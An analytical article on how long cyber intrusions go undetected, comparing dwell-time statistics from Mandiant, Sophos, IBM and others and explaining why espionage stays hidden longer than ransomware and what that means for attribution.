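# Dwell time: how long intrusions stay undetected, and what that means for attribution

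## What is dwell time, and why does attribution depend on it?

Dwell time is the gap, usually counted in days, between an intruder's first unauthorised access to a computer system and the discovery of the intrusion. Most published figures come from incident responders, the firms or teams that victims call in to investigate and end an intrusion. One much-quoted series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned responder that has published statistics on its own cases since 2010. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025.

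Security teams mostly treat dwell time as a measure of how well they detect intruders. It also affects attribution, which means identifying who carried out an intrusion. Attribution ranges from weak, where an analyst links a break-in to a cluster of activity seen in other break-ins, to strong, where a government names a state, a military unit or a person. The cluster may have no name beyond a catalogue number. Attribution of any strength depends on evidence, which investigators can only start collecting once someone has noticed the break-in.

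### An invented intrusion

Take an engineering firm with designs worth stealing.

| Date | Event | Days since initial compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An intruder breaks in through the firm's VPN gateway (initial compromise) | 0 |
| 5 March | The intruder logs in to a file server (spread) | 2 |
| 14 April | The intruder copies design files to a computer abroad (exfiltration) | 42 |
| 11 July | A government agency spots the stolen files and telephones the firm the same day (detection) | 130 |
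| 22 August | Incident responders finish their investigation and link the break-in to a known cluster (attribution) | 172 |
| 20 November | The government publicly names the state behind the cluster | 262 |

Staff working from home reach the office network through a VPN gateway. Like a firewall, the gateway is an edge device, meaning that it sits at the border of the network. Edge devices often cannot run endpoint detection software (EDR), which records activity on ordinary computers and servers and flags suspicious behavior. The firm therefore has no EDR on the gateway, where the break-in happens. On 5 March the intruder logs in to the file server with a password captured on the gateway, and the login looks ordinary. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of a victim's systems, leaves the originals in place, so no files go missing in April to alert the firm.

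The delay before anyone names the intruder has three parts:

$$\text{delay} = \text{dwell time} + \text{investigation time} + \text{time to decide whether to speak}$$

Here that is 130 + 42 + 90 = 262 days. Only the investigation and the decision can begin after detection; by then the dwell time has already run its course. Suppose the responders and the government had each worked twice as fast. The public naming would have come on day 196, and no effort made after 11 July could have brought it below day 130. Had the agency never spotted the files, the first term would have no end and the other two would never start. (The last term can also run for ever, since a government may know perfectly well who did it and prefer to keep quiet.)

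In September 2025, extortionists emailed organisations that used Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package for running business operations, claiming to have stolen their documents. Mandiant then found attempts to exploit the software going back to July and successful break-ins in August. Google's analysts attributed the campaign to a suspected cluster of FIN11, a group with a long record of extortion, because the extortionists used a leak site that FIN11 had used before, the malicious code resembled code from an earlier campaign, and the group typically exploits a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, then begins mass extortion weeks later. Investigators could not make these comparisons until someone knew that a break-in had happened.

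### How investigators date the two ends

An intrusion is detected when someone able to act on it recognises that it has happened. An alert that fires in March but goes unread until July therefore does not count as detection in March. The date of detection is usually clear. The victim may discover the intrusion through an alert from its security software or an employee who reports something odd. In external notification, an outside party such as the police, a supplier or a security firm tells the victim. In adversary notification, the intruder tells the victim, typically with a ransom note.

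How an intrusion comes to light depends a good deal on what the intruder is after. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data, or does some other damage, so that its operators can demand payment to undo it. They eventually have to reveal themselves to get paid. Spies collect information, usually for a state, and benefit from staying unnoticed.

A note from the intruder establishes when the victim detected the intrusion, but not who broke in. In the first half of 2025, a cluster that Google labels UNC6040 phoned employees and persuaded them to give up access to company data. The victims later received extortion notes under the brand name ShinyHunters. Mandiant explains that Google tracks the extortion under a separate label, UNC6240, because so much time passed between the thefts and the demands.

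The start is much harder to date. It is the initial compromise, when an intruder first gains unauthorised access, and investigators almost always have to reconstruct it afterwards. In the Oracle cases, the start is August, when a break-in succeeded, even though someone was already trying in July. STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, therefore gives an incident record separate fields for the first malicious action, the initial compromise, the first exfiltration and the discovery.

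To fill in such a record, investigators rely heavily on logs, the records computers keep of logins, connections and other activity. Organisations delete logs after a set period, known as log retention. If the engineering firm keeps logs for 90 days, the oldest it has on 11 July date from 12 April. The responders can see the copying on 14 April, but not the earlier entry through the gateway or the move to the file server. Unless some other trace survives, they will record a dwell time of 88 days instead of the true 130.

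The executive edition of Mandiant's annual *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder send commands to a machine from outside). Their dwell time averaged 393 days, and victims with the standard 90 days of logs could not establish how the intruder had got in. Some intruders also wipe logs and falsify the dates on files they have changed. Evidence is even harder to preserve on edge devices, because they have little storage and a routine reboot can erase it.

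When Mandiant sorts its cases by length, it counts from the "first evidence of malicious activity". The intrusion may have begun before the earliest trace that anyone finds, so the recorded dwell time is usually a lower bound, and often nobody can tell how much longer the true dwell time was. The start is especially hard to date when an intruder uses stolen passwords, because the first trace may be a login with valid credentials, and an earlier login by the same intruder could easily pass for the employee's own.

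Responders can also overstate dwell time. One group sometimes breaks in and passes its access to another, and dating everything from the first group's arrival makes the second group's stay look longer than it was. This probably matters less than it used to when dwell time is counted in days. Mandiant puts the median time to such a hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

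### Two usages of the term

Security writers use "dwell time" for two slightly different intervals. Mandiant currently defines it as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before detection. Five years earlier, when it was part of FireEye, the company defined it as "the duration between the start of a cyber intrusion and when it is identified" (quoted in Security MEA's *FireEye releases the FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2021 report*, 2021). Google Cloud (2024) combined the two definitions, describing dwell time as the period an attacker is on a system "from compromise to detection".

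The two intervals are the same if the intruder stays until someone notices, but they differ if the intruder leaves earlier. If the engineering firm's intruder had logged out for the last time on 30 April, the intruder would have been present for 58 days, but the time from compromise to discovery would still be 130 days. Responders do see such cases. ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) reports that outsiders had been alerting more of Mandiant's clients to "historic or ongoing compromise", where "historic" means that the compromise had already ended.

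For attribution, dwell time is best defined as the time from compromise to discovery, even if the intruder leaves sooner. An intruder who has left is no easier to identify than one who is still there, and may well be harder, since investigators have no live activity to watch. The difference between how long the intruder is present and how long the intrusion goes undiscovered is greatest for a thief who knows exactly what to take. Someone may break in, copy one set of files and leave the same night, yet the theft may stay undiscovered for years.

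### Breakout time and IBM's figures

Breakout time measures how fast an intruder moves. CrowdStrike (2026), another security firm, defines it as the time between initial access and movement to a second system, and reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. In the invented case it is two days, from the gateway on 3 March to the file server on 5 March. A short breakout time leaves defenders little chance to stop an intrusion from spreading, but it does not indicate how long the intrusion will go undetected.

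IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2023) uses measures that are easier to confuse with dwell time. It defines "time to identify" as the time an organisation takes to uncover a breach, and "time to contain" as the time it then takes to resolve the breach and restore service. The engineering firm's time to identify would be 130 days. Its time to contain would run from 11 July until it had shut the intruder out and got its systems working again. Time to contain has no fixed relation to how long attribution takes, since responders may lock an intruder out in a week but need months to work out who it was, or never manage it.

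IBM's numbers are far larger than Mandiant's. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a news article on the latest edition, organisations took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it. IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that one of them is wrong. IBM publishes means, while Mandiant publishes medians. IBM's research partner, the Ponemon Institute, collects its data through interviews (3,470 at 600 organisations for the 2025 edition), whereas Mandiant draws on its own investigations.

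The populations also differ. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* traces 26% of the breaches to human error and 23% to IT failure, so a malicious attack was not the root cause of roughly half. A customer database that an administrator mistakenly leaves open to the internet has a time to identify, but it has no dwell time unless somebody breaks in. IBM also warns that its sampling was not scientific and that margins of error should not be applied to the results.

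### Median and mean

Suppose a responder closes five cases in a year, with dwell times of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 400 days. The median is the middle value, 9 days. The mean is the total divided by the number of cases, 436 / 5, or about 87 days. The mean is far from all five dwell times because the 400-day case makes up nearly all of the total.

If the longest intrusion had lasted 800 days instead of 400, the mean would rise to about 167 days and the median would stay at 9. The median is therefore a fair guide to the typical case but a very poor one to the extremes, which are often the cases that matter most in espionage. The median also depends on the mix of cases. A responder who takes on many ransomware cases, each lasting a few days, will report a lower median even if no victim has become better at detecting spies.

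Neither number includes intrusions that nobody found. Statisticians call this truncation, which means that whether a case appears in the dataset depends on the value being measured. If the responder could add one never-detected intrusion to the five, it would go at the far end of the list. The median would move to 14.5 days, halfway between 9 and 20, and the mean could no longer be calculated, because one of the values would have no upper limit.

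### Who has to notice

Someone must detect an intrusion before it can be attributed, but it doesn't have to be the victim. In the invented case, the agency might have been watching the computer abroad when the files arrived, and it could then have known whose computer it was before the firm knew of any theft. Published statistics generally count to the day the victim learns of the intrusion, so they can overstate how long nobody had detected it.

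This point applies most strongly when a thief only wants a copy of something, such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, while the developer's own copy keeps working. A thief who wants to use the model rather than sell it back has no reason to send a ransom note. If the developer's monitoring misses the copying, discovery depends on an outsider finding the stolen copy or an intelligence service already watching the thief.

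## How long do intrusions go undetected in incident responders' caseloads?

### Mandiant's cases from 2025

The median dwell time in intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Dwell time depends heavily on the kind of intruder. The median was 9 days for ransomware and 122 days for espionage. It was also 122 days for North Koreans who use false or stolen identities to get IT jobs and earn money for their government. Dwell time is an awkward measure for these workers because the initial compromise is in effect their first day at work, and detection means the employer discovers that they are impostors.

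Victims detected 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, after a median of 9 days. They learned of 34% from an outside party, after a median of 25 days, and of the remaining 14% from the intruder, after a median of 7 days. A year earlier, victims detected 43% themselves and learned of another 43% from outside parties.

Outside parties seem to have been about as slow to notify victims in 2025 as in 2024, although Mandiant calls the 25 days a significant increase from 11. The two figures probably cover different groups. For 2024, Google Cloud gave 26 days for notification by outside parties and 5 for notification by intruders, so the 11 must be a median for both groups pooled. The 25 looks like a median for outside parties alone, since a chart in the same edition of M-Trends gives 26 days for that group and 7 for intruders' notes. Pooling those two groups would give 25 only if almost no intruder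 had waited between 8 and 25 days to make contact, which is hard to believe.

The median also hides a long tail, which Mandiant breaks down as follows.

| Dwell time | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 | Implied number of cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 15% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 171 |
| 8 to 30 days | 16% | 17.6% | 20.1% | 83 |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36% | 23.9% | 26.7% | 110 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 23 |
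| 1 to 5 years | 18% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 24 |
| 5 years or more | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1 |

In 2025, 11.6% of the intrusions lasted more than six months and 6.0% more than a year, down from 13.4% and 7.5% in 2024, even though the median rose. Only the share lasting between a week and six months grew.

The last column is an inference. Mandiant describes its caseload as more than 500,000 hours of work, but the percentages fit a total of 412 investigations, 54 of them ransomware. On that count, 48 victims had an undetected intruder for over six months. The count also suggests that a small number of cases can move the median. The share of cases discovered within a week fell 3.6 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, which is about 15 cases.

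### The series since 2011

Each edition of M-Trends covers the year before the one in its title. The years below are when the investigations took place, and the medians are in days.

| Year | Median, all cases | Median, victim detected it | Median, victim was told | Share that victims detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
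| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The median rose in 2025 for the third time, after increases from 99 to 101 days in 2017 and from 10 to 11 in 2024. Google Cloud reported the 2024 increase at the time. The 2025 increase is the largest of the three, and it is the first time the median has risen two years running. Some commentators presented the 2025 figure as a historic reversal. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* (2026), for example, wrongly calls it "the first increase since Mandiant began tracking in 2010".

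Mandiant has offered two explanations for the rise in median dwell time. In the executive edition of the report, it says it responded to enough long-running espionage and North Korean IT worker incidents to pull the median up. In the blog post announcing the report, it says the shift "likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". Under the first explanation, the median could rise without any intruder becoming harder to find.

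The evidence in the report slightly favours the first explanation. Espionage groups made up 16% of the clusters Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8%, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Another 37% of clusters had no known motive. These are shares of clusters, not cases, and one cluster can account for many cases. The extra cases also fell in the range of dwell times that includes four months, the typical figure for espionage. The share of intrusions lasting over six months shrank, whereas we would expect it to grow if intruders in general had become better at hiding.

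The rise wasn't worldwide either. In the Americas, the median rose from 10 days to 12, and North Korean IT workers were among the intruders Mandiant encountered most often there. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median fell from 27 days to 20. Judging by the percentages for that region, however, it had only 67 cases, so a handful of investigations could account for the change.

### Sophos, IBM and a law firm

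Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the latest annual report from another security firm, gives a median dwell time of three days across 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. About 69% of the cases came from customers who pay Sophos to monitor their systems continuously, and the rest from incident response, in which Sophos investigates after something has gone wrong. The median was two days for monitored customers and five days for incident-response cases. Incident-response cases that did not involve ransomware had the longest median, at six days.

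Three days was still long enough for intruders to steal data. Sophos found that intruders who copied data out typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began, and less than two hours before anyone detected it. Quick detection also did little for attribution, since about 84% of the cases Sophos classed as data exfiltration had no defined culprit. In many of these cases, the intruders took the data and left without identifying themselves or making contact.

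IBM reports much longer detection times, and they have changed little. Organisations took a mean of 191 days to identify a breach in the 2017 edition of its study, 212 in 2021 and 181 in 2025. SecureWorld reported a mean of 183 days for the 2026 edition, which covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

The time to identify and contain a breach rose 2.5%, to 247 days, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary. Most of the rise was in containment, which took four days longer, while identification took two days longer. In IBM's own series, the total rose in 2021, fell in 2022, stayed at 277 days in 2023 and then fell twice, which is not the "five consecutive years of improvement" that the summary describes.

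Another law firm, BakerHostetler, publishes figures from the incidents it handles for clients. ComplexDiscovery's *Cybersecurity in Transition* gives the firm's median dwell time for 2024 as three days across all incidents, the same as Sophos'. Where criminals took over an account and used it to divert a payment, the median was 18 days. That period ends when someone recognises the fraudulent transfer, which may be some time after the first sign of trouble in the account.

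### Why the figures differ

Much of the largest gap, between Mandiant's 14 days and IBM's 183, comes from the choice of average. Mandiant's mean can be estimated from the distribution in the table above. It must be at least 46 days, which is what it would be if every case had ended on the first day of its band. It would be about 117 days if every case had ended in the middle of its band, counting the one case of five years or more as exactly five. A mean of around 100 days is therefore plausible and would account for about half of the gap.

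The rest of the gap probably comes from which cases each dataset includes. IBM studies data breaches, and the 2025 edition covered those that compromised between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 investigations. An intrusion that the victim catches on the first day, before any data is stolen, can appear in Mandiant's dataset but will hardly ever appear in IBM's. IBM also counts accidents, but these narrow the gap by lowering its average. In the 2025 edition, organisations took 162 days to identify a breach caused by an insider's error, and 192 days to identify one that began with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password or opening a malicious file.

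The firms' clients also differ. About 84% of the organisations in the Sophos data have fewer than 1,000 employees, and 56% have 250 or fewer. Manufacturing is the largest sector. Mandiant works most often for technology and financial companies, which have more that a foreign intelligence service might want. Small manufacturers mostly attract criminals, who work quickly.

Which cases enter the data also depends on who pays for the investigation and when. A company that hires a responder for a full investigation usually has a serious problem that its own staff couldn't handle. If an employee spots a stolen password being used and resets it within the hour, nobody calls a responder, and the case never enters this kind of dataset. If the company already pays for continuous monitoring, the provider investigates the same small incident as part of the service, so it counts. This is one reason to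 be careful with the contrast between two days and five at Sophos. Monitoring probably finds intruders sooner, but it also adds minor incidents that an unmonitored company wouldn't have paid anyone to investigate.

Even a change in price can alter the caseload. Sophos's cases of attempted business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over a work email account to commit fraud, quadrupled from the year before. The firm had begun selling investigations by the hour, so companies could afford to have a suspicious login checked. It doubts that the crime itself grew that much.

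Missing logs can also make an intrusion look shorter than it was, as they did for the engineering firm. Sophos reports that problems with log retention doubled in its latest cases, largely because of firewalls that keep records for only seven days by default, or 24 hours on some devices. Some of its shortest dwell times may therefore be underestimates.

All these publishers have something to sell. Mandiant's announcement of M-Trends also promotes the company's services. Sophos (2026) recommends round-the-clock monitoring through managed detection "or equivalent capabilities", and its two-day median comes from its own managed detection service. IBM, which sells security software, reports that companies making extensive use of AI and automation in security shortened their breaches by 80 days. Those companies probably also have larger security teams and budgets, so the tools may explain only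 part of the difference. This doesn't mean the numbers are invented, and Sophos publishes a redacted version of its case data that anyone can check. But a company that sells detection can present a falling median as proof that its products work and a rising one as a reason to buy more, so the publishers' explanations deserve more suspicion than their counts.

### How a change of caseload moves the median

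Suppose every criminal intrusion lasts 5 days, every espionage intrusion lasts 120 days, and a responder's caseload is 60% espionage one year and 40% the next.

| | Espionage 60% of cases | Espionage 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 120 days | 5 days |
| Mean | 74 days | 51 days |

The median falls by 96%, even though no victim has detected anything sooner. This is a composition effect, which means the average changes because the mix of cases being averaged changes. Since there are only two possible durations, the median is the duration of whichever group is in the majority. It therefore jumps when the majority changes, while the mean moves much less.

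Real cases vary, which softens the jump. Suppose instead that each kind of intrusion has a fixed chance of detection per day, set so that victims discover half of the criminal intrusions within 5 days and half of the espionage intrusions within 120. If $p$ is the share of espionage cases, the overall median $m$ is the day on which half of all cases are still undetected:

$$p \cdot 2^{-m/120} + (1-p) \cdot 2^{-m/5} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

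The median is 33 days when $p = 0.6$ and 11 days when $p = 0.4$. Even in this less extreme version, a shift of 20 percentage points in the caseload cuts the median by two-thirds without any improvement in defences.

Mandiant's median dwell time fell by 97% between 2011 and 2025, from 416 days to 14. Ransomware became a large business over those years, so a shift in cases from espionage to extortion could have caused a steep decline even if Mandiant's clients had not improved their security. A change in the mix of cases could also explain the single-year drop from 56 days in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

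Intruders can also shorten dwell time by acting faster. A ransomware gang that encrypts its victim's files on the fifth day instead of the twentieth reduces dwell time by 15 days, even if the victim did nothing to detect the intrusion. Sophos attributes the low median in its cases to faster attackers as well as faster defenders. In its latest data, intruders first tried to reach Active Directory, the system that controls logins and permissions on most Windows networks, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in, far sooner than the year before. The time from that attempt to detection grew by 16%.

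### Did detection improve?

Some of the decline seems real. The simplest evidence is that the share of Mandiant's clients who discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017. A change in the kind of intruder doesn't obviously explain this rise, because ransomware adds cases in which the intruder tells the victim, and Mandiant's historical series counts those as external discoveries. But the share fell back to 37% in 2022, while median dwell time kept falling, from 101 days in 2017 to 16. Better detection by victims may account for much of the early decline, but something else must have driven a good part of the later one.

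Victims who detected intrusions themselves also became faster, with the median falling from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. Ransom notes can't have caused this drop, because this group excludes intrusions revealed by a note. A change in the mix of intruders still could have, because a ransomware gang in a hurry is noisier than a spy, and a victim may notice it before the note arrives.

Mandiant reports that victims learned of 59% of non-ransomware intrusions within 30 days in 2025, compared with 31% of all intrusions, including ransomware, in 2018. Ransomware made up only 13% of the 2025 caseload, too little to produce the median dwell time of 14 days by itself.

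Ransomware isn't the only quick crime, of course, so it is worth pushing the test as far as the data allow. Mandiant saw intruders make money, or try to, in 30% of its 2025 investigations. Assume, against the evidence, that every one of these came to light within 30 days. (The North Korean IT workers are in this group, and half of them lasted more than four months.) In total, 61.6% of all cases came to light that quickly. Taking out the 30% leaves 31.6 of the remaining 70 percentage points:

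$$\frac{61.6 - 30}{100 - 30} \approx 45\%$$

So at least 45% of the cases with no sign of a financial motive were detected within a month, still well above the 31% for all 2018 cases. A rise in the number of criminals who get as far as making money cannot explain the difference.

The test cannot distinguish spies from criminals whom victims threw out before they could make money, so the remaining 70% contains an unknown number of failed criminals as well as spies. More failed criminals in 2025 than in 2018 would raise the percentage. If they failed because victims noticed them in time, defence has improved, though not against espionage.

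Victims also discovered a larger share of ransomware cases themselves in 2025, 41% compared with 30% in 2024, according to Mandiant. This can raise the median dwell time, because the ransomware cases that victims detected themselves had a median of 12 days, compared with five days for those that the attackers announced.

IBM's nearly flat series is weaker evidence against improvement than it looks. Its mean depends mostly on the longest cases, and a company that learned to stop intruders before they reached any data would drop out of the study. Because the slow cases would remain, the average could stay near 190 days even as security improved.

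There is little evidence on whether espionage is detected sooner than it used to be. The median for espionage cases in 2025, 122 days, is longer than Mandiant's median for all cases in any year since 2016. If the 2011 caseload, which had a median of 416 days, was mostly espionage, then victims now find spies much sooner than they did. If it was more mixed, the improvement could be larger or smaller, depending on how long the other cases lasted. Mandiant's historical series can't show which is true because it divides intrusions by who detected them, not by the intruder's motive. Caseloads also leave out any espionage that nobody has detected.

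## Why does espionage stay hidden longer than ransomware?

Among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was nine days for ransomware and 122 days for espionage. Several differences between criminals and spies could explain the gap. Spies typically send no ransom note, damage nothing, want to keep their access, and have government funding. Because these traits usually occur together, the best way to find out which ones matter is to look at intruders who have only some of them, such as criminals who steal data quietly or North Koreans who get in by applying for a job.

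### The ransom note

Ransomware gangs often end their dwell time by revealing themselves. In 44% of the ransomware cases, Mandiant's clients learned of the intrusion from the attacker, through a ransom demand or because the ransomware had run. An outside party told them in another 15%, and they discovered the rest themselves. In cases without ransomware, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker only 10% of the time.

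A rough calculation shows how much these announcements shorten dwell time. The detection hazard is the chance per day that an intrusion not yet detected will be detected. If it stays constant, it equals ln 2 divided by the median dwell time, which gives about 7.7% per day for ransomware and 0.57% for espionage. Announcements account for 44% of ransomware detections, so they should account for 44% of the hazard. Without them, the ransomware median would be:

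$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.56 \times 0.077} \approx 16 \text{ days}$$

So if no gang had announced itself, victims and outsiders would still have found half of them in a little over two weeks. The model is crude. It predicts that 90% of ransomware cases come to light within 30 days, but the true share was 78%. It also assumes that the gangs who announced themselves were no harder to find than the others, and they may well have been. But even if detection really took twice as long, most of the gap between ransomware and espionage would remain.

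Espionage probably stays hidden longer because ransomware gangs do a lot that defenders can detect before they encrypt anything. Victims who discovered the gang themselves took a median of 12 days, and those who heard from an outside party took eight. Since Mandiant counts running ransomware as the attacker announcing itself, most of these victims presumably caught the gang while it was still preparing. A gang that wants a large ransom has to do many things on many machines in a short time to take control of much of the network and, preferably, destroy the backups. Sophos suspects that the pressure to act before defenders can stop them makes criminals easier to notice than they would like to be. A spy may need to do far less. Mandiant saw several espionage groups linked to China go after particular people or subjects.

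### What an extra day of access is worth

A ransomware gang gets paid once, at the end of the attack, and each day of preparation gives the victim another chance to detect and remove it. With the 16-day median from the calculation above, a gang that needs $T$ days to prepare has a $2^{-T/16}$ chance of finishing undetected. That chance is 42% if it needs 20 days and 81% if it needs five, so working four times as fast nearly doubles its chance of reaching the ransom demand.

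A spy who reads a ministry's email gets something new every day. If each day of access yields information worth $v$ and the daily risk of detection is $h$, the expected total is $v/h$. Halving the risk doubles the total, so the spy has reason to be careful, even if that means working more slowly.

Mandiant describes criminals in 2025 as working for immediate impact, and spies and malicious insiders as working for persistence. Sophos found that criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, when fewer people are around to react. In 2025, a suspected Chinese espionage cluster and a criminal cluster both broke in through the same flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a system for sharing documents. The spies mostly explored the network and secured their access, while the criminals went on to deploy ransomware. Their aims differed even though they got in the same way, but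 Mandiant gives no dwell times for the two, so the case doesn't show how much longer the spies stayed undetected.

Some criminals also profit from staying hidden. According to Verizon figures described in Quartz's *One in 10 data breaches discovered in 2016 had gone undetected*, breaches that took months or longer to discover were largely espionage, misuse of access by insiders, and point-of-sale intrusions, in which thieves collect card numbers from shops' payment systems. Card thieves want money, as ransomware gangs do, but they collect more numbers each day they stay, and they often stayed hidden for as long as spies. The length of an intrusion therefore seems to depend less on whether the intruder is a criminal or a spy than on whether the intruder has more to gain by staying.

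### Theft that breaks nothing

People notice ransomware because they can't open their files, but they can carry on working after a spy copies the files. Verizon's *2020–2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* (2020), which covers seven years of breach data, found that intruders took between minutes and weeks to get data out in 88% of espionage breaches. The time to discovery, known for 125 breaches, was much longer.

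| Time to discovery | Share of espionage breaches |
|---|---|
| Hours or less | 4% |
| Days | 13% |
| Weeks | 14% |
| Months | 30% |
| Years | 39% |

Most victims therefore found out long after the first files were stolen. The most common clues were suspicious network traffic, in 48% of cases, and antivirus alerts, in 23%. Both come from the intruder's tools and connections, so an intruder who leaves few such traces gives the victim little else to notice. That may be why Mandiant's clients learned of 37% of intrusions without ransomware from outsiders, compared with 15% of ransomware intrusions.

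The lack of damage can't fully explain the difference, though. Ransomware gangs also do no visible damage until they encrypt something, and many victims detect them before then.

### Unmonitored machines and ordinary logins

Spies prefer to work where defenders can see little. Like edge devices, many hypervisors (the software that lets one physical server run many virtual computers) cannot run EDR. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can reach data on the virtual computers without logging in to them, so EDR installed on them has nothing to record. Spies also prefer valid passwords to malware, because a login by a known account looks like normal activity. Mandiant describes four espionage campaigns in which intruders posed as legitimate users and stayed in some networks for years.

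In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the zero-days of 2025, flaws that intruders exploited before a fix was available. Just over half of the exploitation they attributed to state espionage groups involved edge devices and security appliances. They found 14 zero-days in edge devices altogether and think this is an undercount, because evidence of a break-in is hard to find on a device that nobody can monitor.

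Criminals also use these hiding places. One cluster that deploys Akira, the ransomware Mandiant met most often in 2025, gets in through known flaws in edge devices, and gangs increasingly encrypt whole hypervisors. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recounts a case in which attackers launched ransomware from a webcam on the company's network. Criminals also often use logins that look ordinary. Stolen or guessed passwords and other compromised identities were the root cause of 67% of Sophos's cases, yet the median dwell time across all its cases was three days. An intruder with a valid password evidently doesn't stay hidden for long after rushing through the network.

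Spies also stayed hidden for a long time before they moved to edge devices. In Verizon's 2020 data, 88% of espionage breaches involved an ordinary desktop or laptop, and over the full seven years 90% involved malware. Among breaches that involved hacking, spies used stolen credentials in 30%, compared with 63% for intruders in general. Yet most of these espionage breaches took months or years to discover. Good monitoring software was probably less common then, so an office laptop may have been nearly as safe a place to hide as a firewall is now. If so, spies moved to edge devices because defenders learned to watch laptops, and the move has helped them keep an advantage they already had.

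### Patience, custom tools and unknown flaws

A state can pay a team for months before the team produces anything. Cybersecurity Dive, summarising Verizon's findings, reports that more than a quarter of espionage campaigns took days to achieve the initial compromise, while 70% of other breaches took minutes. This is evidence that espionage teams are patient before the break-in, which doesn't count towards dwell time. It is reasonable to infer that they are equally patient once inside, but these figures don't measure that.

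States can also afford zero-days, which help an intruder get in without setting off an alarm because security products can't yet recognize the attack. But other groups use them too. By Google's count, makers of commercial spyware were the first to exploit 15 of the zero-days of 2025, states 12 and financially motivated criminals nine (Computer Weekly, 2026). Spies don't always need zero-days, either. In 2025, several suspected Chinese espionage clusters exploited a flaw in SAP's business software after SAP had released a fix.

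The evidence on custom tools is mixed. One Chinese espionage group that Mandiant follows builds programs that exist only in a device's memory, and it thoroughly removes traces of its activity. But Mandiant finds that groups seeking long-term access generally use as little custom malware as possible and rely on tools already on the victim's systems. This takes skill and discipline more than expensive tools. A state's money probably matters most because the group doesn't need to make money quickly from the intrusion.

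### North Korean IT workers

Comparing spies with North Korea's IT workers helps show how much technical stealth matters. The IT workers need hardly any, because their employers give them accounts. Yet their median dwell time matched that of spies, and several of those Mandiant found had been in place for more than a year.

Security Affairs' *North Korea-linked IT Workers Are Getting Hired Inside Western Companies* (2026) reports on five cases that the security firm Huntress confirmed in 2026, in jobs ranging from IT to sales and healthcare. The workers often did the work they were paid for, which is why they are hard to detect with ordinary security tools. Fortune describes such workers writing and testing code, discussing bugs and joining video meetings. According to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), many are exceptionally good at their jobs until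 they steal data or try to extort an employer who wants to fire them.

An intruder whose access looks ordinary can stay hidden for four months without a zero-day, custom malware or an unmonitored device. Verizon's 2016 data supports this, since insiders also misused access they had been given, and their breaches were among the slowest to be discovered.

Technical stealth may still matter for spies. A spy who breaks in from outside has no employment contract to explain the login, and may need considerable technical skill to look as ordinary as a salaried programmer does without trying. The workers also have a strong reason to stay, because they are paid every month. Their cases therefore can't show whether they last because their access looks ordinary or because they have no reason to do anything conspicuous.

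The identical medians are also partly a coincidence. Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 caseload whose starting point it could identify, and most of those insiders were North Korean workers. In a caseload of about 412, that is at most 25 cases. Some of these workers are probably exposed by investigations that start outside the company. HR Dive reports that two Americans received prison sentences in April 2026 for helping such workers get jobs at more than 100 employers. An investigation like that can expose many workers at once, whatever security software their employers use.

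### Criminals who only copy data

If silence and a lack of damage were enough to keep an intrusion hidden for months, criminals who copy data and leave should be about as hard to detect as spies. Data theft made up 12.7% of Sophos's latest cases, the highest share since the company began these reports in 2021. Sophos could not attribute about 84% of its data theft cases, whereas ransomware gangs usually give at least a brand name in their demands.

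These thefts don't seem to have stayed hidden for long. The median for all incident-response cases without ransomware was six days, and across every type of attack, detection typically came within two hours of the copying. This is only weak evidence against the idea that silence is enough to keep an intrusion hidden. Sophos's report gives no separate dwell time for data theft. Some of the thieves were ransomware gangs that defenders stopped before they could encrypt anything, so they had not planned to be quiet. In other cases, Sophos never learned whether the client had received a demand. Most of the culprits were also unidentified, so some could have been spies.

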